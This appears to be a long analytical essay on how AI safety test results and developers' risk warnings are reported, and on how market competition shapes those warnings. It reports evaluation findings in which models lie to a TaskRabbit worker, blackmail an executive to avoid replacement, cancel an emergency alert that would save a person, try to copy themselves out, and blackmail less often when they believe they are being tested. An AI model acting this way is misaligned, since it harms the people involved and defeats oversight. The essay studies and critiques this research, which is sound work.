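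The historian Yuval Noah Harari later retold the story. In his *New York Times* essay, reposted by apicciano in *What Happens When the Bots (and AI) Compete for Your Love?*, the experimenters still ask the model to reason out loud, and Harari concludes that GPT-4 has the equivalent of a "theory of mind", an ability to work out what other people think. On the TV show *Morning Joe* in autumn 2024, he told a simpler version in which OpenAI gives the model a CAPTCHA test, and the model finds TaskRabbit and asks a worker for help. A co-host called the example terrifying.

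Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compares Harari's version with the transcript and calls it "wildly misleading". It also fairly points out that his version is nearly identical to the one in the system card, which had already left out the human help. But the essay got details wrong too. On 14 April 2026, the magazine corrected a passage that had misdescribed how humans guided the model. The corrected text still says OpenAI's researchers gave the instructions, although it names ARC as the place where the experiment was run. The essay also argues that OpenAI made its product sound scarier than it is, but doesn't mention that the same pages of the system card call the model ineffective.

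### The blackmail test

Anthropic published a more dramatic result in May 2025, in the 120-page system card for its model Claude Opus 4. Testers had placed the model in a fictional company and let it read emails showing that a newer system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They had also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, according to the passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. The model attempted blackmail in 84 percent of runs even when the emails described a replacement that shared its values.

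Many reporters chose this finding from those 120 pages. Fortune (2025) collected phrases from the headlines, including "will scheme" and "resorted to blackmail". Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) explained that Anthropic had placed the model at level 3 on its four-point risk scale, largely because it might help people produce nuclear and biological weapons, and had added safeguards as a result. The weapons risk was the finding that changed how Anthropic released the model, but the headline did not mention it.

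The articles were often more careful than their headlines. PC Gamer put the 84 percent figure in its headline but told readers in the article that it "requires context". The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* reported Anthropic's point that the model could only choose between blackmail and accepting its replacement. Someone who saw only the headlines would have missed that condition, which was the most important one in the test. These are a few examples, and nobody has counted how the average report treated the test.

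In June, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* extended the test to 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an email agent at an invented firm. In the main version, Alex's goal was to serve American interests, but the firm was turning towards a global outlook, and an executive, Kyle, planned to replace Alex that afternoon with a system that shared it. Other versions removed the conflict over goals, or both the conflict and the threat of replacement. The table gives blackmail rates for six of the models. Each rate in the first two columns is based on 100 runs.

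| Model | Threat of replacement and conflicting goals | Threat of replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers developed this scenario by repeatedly revising the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to do harm. They also closed off the alternatives with emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic explained that steering all misbehaviour into one kind of act made it easier to measure and compare. That is a sound reason, but it means that 96 percent is the rate for one prompt written to produce blackmail and can't be used to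 estimate how often Claude would blackmail anyone in an office. Anthropic wrote at the time that it knew of no such case in real use.

VentureBeat put the highest rate, "up to 96%", in its headline and claimed in a chart caption that leading models had shown rates between 65 and 96 percent. Five of the 16 models in the main version of the test were below that range, including Claude Opus 3 at 51 percent and three others that were above zero but no higher than 15 percent.

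In one of the study's experiments, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test or a real deployment, and ran this 500 times. The model went on to blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5 percent of those where it stated that it was in a test. It called the situation a test three times as often as it called it real, so the overall blackmail rate must have been between 16 and 30 percent, depending on what it did when it gave no verdict. Without the instruction, the rate was at least 86 percent.

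This result can be read in two ways, both too complicated for a headline. Sceptics can conclude that merely raising the possibility of a test eliminates most of the blackmail. Anthropic concluded, more worryingly, that artificial tests might understate what models would do in real situations, but added that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

The researchers also built a version in which the model could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, and most of the models they tested in it cancelled the alert at least some of the time. Fortune (2025) kept Anthropic's own description of this scenario, "extremely contrived", next to the result.

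Later retellings were less precise. At the Royal Institution in London in July 2025, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server, and told the audience, "This has already happened." Quanta Magazine responded with transcripts from the testing group Apollo Research, in which the chatbot had been told to pursue its goal at all costs. But Hinton told the magazine that his remarks came from a paragraph in the Claude 4 system card, so the rebuttal may concern a different test. Willison mentions an episode in that card in which testers tricked Claude into trying to smuggle out a backup of itself. Readers can't easily tell which experiment either side means.

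### Expectations and criti-hype

According to sociologists who study expectations, such stories matter even when a detail is wrong, partly because forecasts about a technology affect what people do now. Vicsek and colleagues summarise research showing that shared expectations align investors, researchers and officials behind a project, justify public policy, and attract money by creating confidence in what the technology will become. A company that has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power depends on that confidence long before anyone can check the forecast.

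Researchers in this tradition usually reserve "hype" for enthusiastic predictions, but some include frightening ones. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts the seller's claims about a product's power and turns the promise into a threat. Harari's *Morning Joe* story fits this description well. He meant it as a warning, but he described GPT-4 as showing more initiative than the testers observed. Quanta's essay goes further and calls such stories advertising, which is a claim about why companies publish them and needs separate evidence.

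There is a good defence of the tests. The models wrote the lie and the threats without being told to. Crash tests are contrived too, but a carmaker that published its failures would not normally be accused of exaggerating. Anthropic described its prompts, released its code and included the control runs in which no model blackmailed anyone, which is more than a company needs to do if it only wants a frightening headline. A newspaper can responsibly report such a result if it also reports the test conditions.

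The result also does not depend on believing that a model wants to survive. Quanta quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell at length against that idea, but she also warned that if such systems get access to a bank account, "even if they're just role-playing, it could still have catastrophic effects".

This reply defends the experiment and careful reports of it, but not retellings that omit the conditions, because the test found only that models did this under those conditions. It helps to distinguish critics who have checked a claim about capability from those who have only repeated it. Someone who reads the TaskRabbit transcript and still finds the invented disability disturbing is not engaging in criti-hype. The GPT-4 system card is harder to defend than the Anthropic study because OpenAI removed some of the conditions before any journalist saw the story.

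### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned in a post on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race toward superintelligence. Like the 2023 pause letter, the post presented the race as the source of the danger. Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had already made much the same argument.

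The posts differed in reach. Coxon's passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", drew 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with the warning that "the world is in peril", reached about one million in 48 hours. These figures cover somewhat different periods, but the gaps are too large for that to matter much.

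The responses from Anthropic that Lichtenberg reports came from individual researchers on X, who supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, a safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". When an employee leaves, reporters rarely get this kind of confirmation from named people who still work at the company. Hubinger is in a position to know whether Anthropic has such a plan, but his extinction figure is a personal estimate rather than a measurement, despite his seniority.

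Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, who had wanted to beat China by innovating faster, called the risk "scary as hell".

Lichtenberg attributes the spread of Coxon's warning mainly to timing. By September 2026 many Americans were already angry at the industry over data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 percent of respondents did not think building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity rates. When Leike resigned, hardly any such opposition existed, and Sharma left just as opinion was turning. This explanation fits the order of events, but people can object to data centres because of their electricity bills without thinking about extinction. Hostility to data centres may or may not have made people readier to share Coxon's warning.

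The other explanation is an availability cascade, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. A cascade can start for reasons as arbitrary as the time of day or an early repost by a large account. It can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and Lichtenberg rightly concludes that Coxon's reach does not make the claim more credible than Sharma's or Hinton's.

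Even so, the article first reports 100 million views of a post, then some paragraphs later describes "over 100 million accounts on X" as telling the reader that talk of an AI apocalypse is now acceptable. A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, and one account can produce several. The total also includes people who scrolled past and people who thought Coxon was wrong.

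## Why competition rewards some warnings and discourages others

Coxon spoke as a former employee. When a company gives the same warning, its customers, investors, recruits, regulators and rivals also hear it, and they can reward or penalize the company. Competition makes these consequences larger. A developer with no close rival can admit a fault or hold back a product and lose little, while one whose rivals are a few weeks behind may lose its customers. It is therefore easier for a company to warn about harms that any developer might cause later, with more powerful models, than to say that a product it already sells is not safe enough.

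### Who hears a warning

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, set out the usual economic argument that buyers who know how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one or refuse it. They doubted that buyers of AI would know enough. A business can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes working code, but it can't easily find out whether the model would help a stranger make a biological weapon, and the victims would mostly be other people. A warning that a model is unreliable therefore reduces sales, but a warning that it is dangerously good at hacking may not, because a bank that wants to find the weaknesses in its own software could take that as a recommendation.

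Companies warn investors about risks because American law requires it. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reported that risk factors filled 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's October share filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. Length is a poor measure of danger, though. The second-longest section in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, came from the quantum-computing company Quantinuum. Companies also have a legal motive to be thorough, since shareholders find it harder to sue a company over a risk it has disclosed.

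Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But a share filing presents every danger as a risk to the business. For example, Anthropic said its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, and the consequences it listed included regulatory intervention and reputational harm. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing said little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argued that the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Mills, however, called these the wildest risk factors in the history of share offerings. Both judgements are defensible, because the filing is extreme compared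 with other companies' filings but milder than Amodei's essay of the month before, which raised the possibility of AI agents taking over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

Investors also consider the financial cost of caution. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised them to watch whether stronger safeguards delay releases or limit income from the best models. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might pay less for the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' interests against its mission. The warnings evidently didn't deter enough investors to stop the share sale in November.

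Recruits are probably the audience most likely to reward a warning about catastrophe. A researcher who worries about AI may prefer an employer who shares the worry, and good researchers are scarce. But the warning can hurt the company later, because people who joined for that reason may resign in public if they decide that the company no longer means what it said, as Leike did at OpenAI.

Governments buy AI as well as regulate it. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. OpenAI agreed to supply the military, while Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Several defence contractors then began moving to other AI providers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. A developer that stresses how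 powerful its model is may also attract unpredictable controls. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) said Washington's changing treatment of that model was bad for investors.

Governments can give a developer a rule that also binds its rivals. Askell and colleagues cite Microsoft's call for regulation requiring companies to invest in reducing the risks of facial recognition. Without such a rule, a company that pays for safeguards is at a disadvantage. But large companies can usually afford compliance more easily than small ones, so critics suspect regulatory capture, in which leading firms shape the rules to their own advantage.

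Rivals want to know whether a competitor will slow down and how far it has got, and a report of a dangerous new ability helps them judge its progress. They also answer criticism in kind. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, reported that Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "safety theater" in a leaked memo, while Altman had accused Anthropic of "doublespeak" in its advertising. Antitrust law gives even friendly rivals a reason to call for a slowdown in public essays rather than discuss or arrange one in private. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that agreements to restrict output can break American antitrust law, and that the possibility of an investigation may be enough to deter useful cooperation on safety.

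The public has little direct influence over a developer, but it can oppose data centres and pressure politicians. Amodei writes that Anthropic's warnings have drawn accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. These critics disagree about how powerful AI is, so no change of tone would satisfy them all.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

All these audiences have trouble telling who is sincere, because a developer that cares nothing for safety can say exactly what a careful one says. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that speakers can make without giving anything up. Cheap talk may well be true, but it can't separate sincere speakers from insincere ones when both want listeners to believe them. A costly signal can, because it requires a sacrifice. Game Theory 101's *Costly Signaling* explains that only people who care enough about an issue will make that sacrifice.

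In a 2023 policy brief, CSET described four kinds of costly signal. A developer can tie its hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink costs by paying in advance for things like testing facilities. It can take on instalment costs, which fall due later, such as continuing checks on its systems. Or it can accept reducible costs, which it pays at the start and may partly recover, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret.

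A commitment constrains a company only if somebody notices when the company breaks it, so a promise that only the company can check does little to constrain it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises from 2023, and only five got credit for reporting safety evaluations. It called for clearer definitions and public verification. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that AI companies write their own commitments, define the risks and choose the tests.

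A delayed release is relatively easy for outsiders to see. Suppose, using invented numbers, that being believed careful is worth 60 to any developer. A careful developer loses 10 for each month it delays a release, and a careless one loses 20. The careful developer loses less because it would have spent some of that time on testing anyway and because it cares about the accidents it avoids.

The careless firm would lose the full 60 by delaying three months, so it gains nothing by imitating a delay that long. The careful firm is willing to wait up to six months. Outsiders who see a delay between those lengths, such as four months, can therefore conclude that the firm is careful. This works only because the careful firm loses less for each month it waits. If both firms lost 20 a month, outsiders couldn't use a delay of any length to tell them apart.

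Now suppose that close rivals take customers during the wait, which raises the monthly costs to 25 and 35. The range shrinks to between 1.7 and 2.4 months. That window of about three weeks is perhaps too short for outsiders to notice, since releases slip by a few weeks for many reasons.

Withholding a model may also advertise its power. If the publicity is worth 30 to either firm, a four-month delay no longer distinguishes the careful firm from the careless one when rivals are distant. The careless firm would delay too, because it would lose 80 from the delay but gain 30 from publicity and 60 from being believed careful.

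| Situation | Monthly cost to careful firm | Monthly cost to careless firm | Value of publicity | Delays that separate the firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant rivals | 10 | 20 | 0 | 3 to 6 months |
| Close rivals | 25 | 35 | 0 | 1.7 to 2.4 months |
| Distant rivals, withholding brings publicity | 10 | 20 | 30 | 4.5 to 9 months |
| Close rivals, withholding brings publicity | 25 | 35 | 30 | 2.6 to 3.6 months |

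A delay that brings publicity can still work as a signal, but the firm has to wait longer. Publicity also makes the signal harder to read, because outsiders rarely know what it is worth to a company. When rivals are distant, a four-month delay is convincing if publicity is worth nothing to the company, but not if it is worth 30.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to explain why caution puts a team at such a disadvantage when its rivals are close. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

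A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if *μ*/(*en*) exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity make everyone less careful. A higher *μ* makes everyone more careful, because winning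 then depends more on skill and less on cutting safety.

The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the danger, but it can lower the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

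The researchers were more surprised to find that the race is safest when developers don't know how far along their rivals are, because a leader that discovers a rival close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead. A developer that publishes alarming test results to warn the public also shows its rivals how far it has got, which in this model can make the race more dangerous.

Later models qualify that result. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager objected that the more capable team doesn't always win, that losers can cause disasters too, and that leading AI labs published their capabilities and still invested significantly in safety, which the original model does not predict. In their own model, published in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. It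 is safer because some rivals learn that they are far apart and compete less.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that change speed over time and respond to each other. Secrecy does harm in this model because a firm that hides its progress can build a lead before its rival reacts. When the risk of disaster is low, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race. At intermediate risk they may race or hold back, and at high risk racing is no longer an equilibrium. A developer could therefore give its rival a selfish reason to slow down by convincing it that the danger is great. However, both firms in the model know the risk from the start, whereas real developers disagree about it.

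Gan (2026) models a possible race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the main scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If the labs all followed the same rule on the share of computing power devoted to capability research, the transition would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1 percent. If only one lab adopted the slower pace, its rivals would slow down only partway to that pace. The 18-month and 75 percent figures are assumptions taken from another group's scenario, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

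*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people played a racing game. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward and a safe move took them one step, but unsafe moves raised the player's own chance of a setback, up to a maximum set at 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, and that players' general attitudes to risk would affect their choices, but they found neither effect.

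In further exploratory analysis, people played unsafe more often after their opponent had done so. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker, because a player's position in the race was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The game also leaves out the shared disaster that makes an AI race alarming, since players endangered only their own winnings.

### When markets and law reward safety

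Drug companies also want to be first, yet they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that regulators, courts and customers penalize companies in established industries for their failures. They expected each of these pressures to be weaker in AI. Besides buyers' lack of information, they pointed out that developers can't measure the risks well and regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology. Liability deters companies less when a disaster would cost more than the company owns. It also does little about harms too diffuse to blame on anyone, such as declining trust in what people read online.

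They then treated responsible development as a choice that depends on what rivals do. A company is more willing to cooperate if it trusts its rivals to do the same and if everyone gains a lot from cooperation. It also helps if the company loses little when rivals fail to cooperate, if it would gain little by failing to cooperate itself, and if everyone suffers when all of them cut corners. Warnings about extinction bear on the last condition because they describe a loss no company would escape. By promising to slow down only if its rivals also slow down, a company limits what it can lose if they refuse.

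Askell and colleagues acknowledged that their argument assumes at least a moderate advantage in being first. In many markets, companies that arrive later do better because they learn from the leader's mistakes. If AI turned out to be like that, developers would lose less by moving cautiously.

### The race to the top

The hopeful alternative is a race to the top, in which companies try to outdo each other on safety. This depends on several conditions, including that customers, staff or governments reward safety. Amodei describes Anthropic's aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". Anthropic (2026) assessed how far this had worked when it issued the third version of its safety policy in February.

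A careful company has to be among the leaders to set an example, because rivals are unlikely to copy a firm that is far behind. Based on the race models, however, its arrival as another leading competitor may make the others go faster. Its example would have to improve their behaviour enough to make up for that.

The people who are supposed to reward developers for safety can do so only if they can recognise it. They can read a system card or notice a scandal, but they can't easily judge how well a company controls its models. A developer might therefore gain more by publishing good safety documents than by doing good safety work.

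Rivals must then copy what the careful company does, and the evidence is strongest for this step. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones. Some companies also added filters against biological weapons similar to Anthropic's. Anthropic credits its own example, which is plausible, although governments were asking all these companies for safety commitments at about the same time. Companies can also follow a rival that weakens its commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomed the new version's risk reports but raised the concern that other companies would use the changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

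Competition may also lead developers to gradually abandon voluntary practices unless those practices become law. Anthropic points to rules in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. But a company can publish a weak plan, and Anthropic wrote that safety had yet to gain "meaningful traction at the federal level".

Finally, a company acting alone must be able to sustain each new measure. Anthropic said that it had introduced its existing safeguards at reasonable cost, but that stricter ones might be impossible without collective action. It cited a RAND report's judgement that protecting models from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects* quotes Amodei saying on a podcast that month that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that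 its safety work made this harder. The race to the top has therefore worked best for measures that one company could sustain alone. It seems much less likely to produce a long delay, because that could give a rival the lead.

### What each account predicts

If most warnings don't commit developers to anything, developers will say whatever each audience rewards. We would expect them to say different things in a race to the bottom than in a race to the top.

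| Account | What developers should say | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Many warnings about future harms that any company might cause, few about their own products, and a different emphasis for each audience | Damaging admissions that no law required |
| Race to the bottom | Support for safety in general, promises that depend on rivals, and weaker promises as rivals get closer | A long delay by one company with a rival close behind |
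| Race to the top | Detailed reports that outsiders can check, and new safety measures that rivals soon match | Rivals that ignore the measures or copy only the retreats |

All three explanations predict that developers will call for regulation. A company trapped in a race to the bottom wants a rule that frees everyone from it, one that believes in a race to the top wants its own standards to become law, and an opportunist may want rules that burden its competitors. Such calls are therefore poor evidence of a developer's motives unless the proposed rule would clearly burden that developer. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 doesn't settle the question of motive, since Gan notes that it provides for safety audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

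The cheap-talk account also implies that developers will find some harms easier to discuss than others. Extinction should be an easy subject, because it lies in the future and no single company would be to blame. A warning about lost jobs may alarm workers while persuading their employers that the product works. Disinformation should be the most awkward of the three, since people can already produce it with models that the companies sell.

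## What developers say about disinformation, lost jobs and extinction

Developers' own statements provide a rough check on these expectations. The longest count covers only OpenAI. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted selected words in 424 articles that the company published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025.

| Word | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
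|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safety | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| risk | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| responsible | 5 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| alignment | 4 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles contained "ethics" or a related word. The article that used such words most announced the hiring of a compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included "ethics".

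These are raw totals, so "safe" and "risk" may have risen partly because OpenAI published more. But its choice of words must also have changed, because between 2022 and 2024 "safe" rose more than tenfold while "alignment", the term for making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, fell from 57 to 40.

The counts show less about which dangers OpenAI had in mind, because a pledge on child safety, a warning about losing control of AI and the name of the board's safety committee all add to the total in the same way. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI engaged in ethics-washing, meaning that it used ethical language to protect its reputation. That term seems odd for a company that hardly used the word "ethics", unless "safety" now serves the same purpose, and a word count can't show whether OpenAI was doing real safety work. Other developers may also have talked differently.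 To find out what developers said about each danger, we have to read their statements.

### Disinformation

In 2019, OpenAI cited the risk of misleading news articles among its reasons for holding back the full version of GPT-2. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that models' ability to manipulate people through "one-on-one interactive disinformation" was among his greatest concerns, the news site Rappler reported. He thought "some regulation would be quite wise" where elections were at stake, according to Tech Brew (2023).

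That December, OpenAI made persuasion one of four risks tracked in the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The others were hacking, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. OpenAI reserved the highest level of persuasion risk for a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interests.

A warning about disinformation implies that a model can write and argue convincingly. In 2019 that was an impressive research result, and by 2023 developers were selling models that could do it.

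In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would stop assessing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. Under the updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

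OpenAI wrote that persuasion did "not fit the criteria", citing its definition of severe harm without further explanation. By that definition, propaganda that swung a national election would not count unless mass casualties or enormous losses followed. OpenAI also left persuasion off its second list, of risks to study but not yet track. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to deal with persuasion by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and investigating misuse.

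One argument for this is that a propaganda campaign depends on fake accounts, an audience and repetition, which a company can observe better after release than in a laboratory test. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that point but denied that it let OpenAI "off the hook". There seems to be no reason a company can't both test a model before release and monitor its use afterwards. Monitoring can catch a propagandist at work, and a test might reveal in advance that a new model is far more persuasive than the last one.

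Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, so competition evidently did not push every developer to drop the subject. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new warning level for models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings.

OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European legal requirements. The framework listed "harmful manipulation", including election interference, as one of four risks. OpenAI described its approach as "exploratory" and still preferred monitoring after release to testing before it. The framework defined three levels of capability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation.

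Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been more concerned with how future models could help a dictator. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, he warned that a personal AI agent that had known someone for years could be far more influential than TikTok, and that a government might use such agents to brainwash much of its population. He listed the actors that worried him, with the Chinese Communist Party first and AI companies last, and suggested that the companies publicly promise not to use their products for propaganda.

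In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Propaganda is not on the list, so the proposal would not let a government block a model for being too good at producing it. Amodei did not explain the omission. One defensible reason would be that a government able to block models for their influence on voters might use that power to stay in office.

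### Lost jobs

At the same Senate hearing in 2023, Altman predicted that GPT-4 would "entirely automate away some jobs" and create others. Tech Brew quotes him as wanting "mostly action by government" to soften the effects. Wilfley and colleagues cite this hearing as evidence that OpenAI's executives deflected attention from lost jobs. Altman passed most of the responsibility to government, but he volunteered that GPT-4 would eliminate some jobs.

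In 2025 Amodei made a much more specific forecast, that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He repeated the figure in January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos and then in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

The essay uses farming to explain his reasoning. When machines first took over part of a farmer's work, the farmer became more productive at the rest. Even if a machine does 90 percent of a job, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10 percent. Employment in an occupation collapses only when machines do nearly everything, and in the past the workers eventually found other occupations.

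Amodei doubts that this last step will work as well with AI. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law call for similar general abilities, so AI with those abilities threatens all three at once and leaves people without a similar job to move to. It will probably also be good at whatever new jobs appear. The change is faster than earlier ones, and developers quickly train their models to overcome weaknesses that would have left work for people.

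Economists have a standard reply based on comparative advantage, which is that even if AI is better at everything, people can still specialise in whatever they are least bad at and trade. Amodei answers that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even small transaction costs could make that trade not worthwhile, and wages might be very low even where people still had something to offer.

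Amodei's timing is easier to question than his mechanism. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, revisited a prediction from the start of 2025 that AI would be writing up to 90 percent of software code within six to nine months. This proved largely true at Anthropic, but at most other businesses the share was about 20 to 40 percent. The jobs forecast depends on the same gap between what AI can do and how fast ordinary companies adopt it. Amodei allowed for slow adoption by giving a range of up to five years, but he gave the same range in both 2025 and 2026, so it isn't clear whether the forecast period ends in 2030 or 2031.

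News coverage also dropped a qualification from the forecast, much as it did with the blackmail test. Amodei wrote that AI "could" displace half of these jobs, but Kahn reported him as predicting that they "will be eliminated". Amodei complained that some people had missed the time range and thought he meant that AI was already displacing workers, which he considered unlikely.

He said many chief executives agreed with him. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* reported in April 2026 that Amodei had again warned of a "serious employment crisis", just after Anthropic unveiled a model it considered too powerful for general release. Altman called this "fear-based marketing", though Axios left it unclear whether he meant the jobs warning, the restricted release or both.

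If he meant the jobs warning, it could work as marketing, because an employer who reads that AI can do a junior analyst's work learns that the product is worth roughly the analyst's salary. In his January essay, Amodei distinguished between customers who want "cost savings", the same work from fewer people, and those who want "innovation", more work from the same people. He wanted to steer customers towards innovation but conceded that any competitive AI company would have to serve some of both.

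It is unclear whether the forecast has won Anthropic any business. Kahn attributes the company's success with large firms partly to its safety work, which made its models more reliable and easier to control. He called the essay "as much a novella-length marketing message" as a prophecy, but added that this did not make Amodei insincere.

Fear may also bring in reluctant users. Axios cites a 20-year-old student who felt she had to learn to use AI to stay competitive in the job market, even though it conflicted with her ethics. Axios thought this was a poor basis for a business, particularly for a company about to go public.

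In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei denied trying to be a "prophet of doom" and wrote that he wanted governments and businesses to have time to adapt. He proposed insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and, if the losses prove large and permanent, a basic income that taxes on "relevant companies" could help fund. Anthropic would presumably be one of those companies, so the proposal could cost it money, although its rivals would have to pay too. He also rejected the idea that AI needed "better marketing", writing that people worry about AI because the risks are real.

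### Extinction and loss of control

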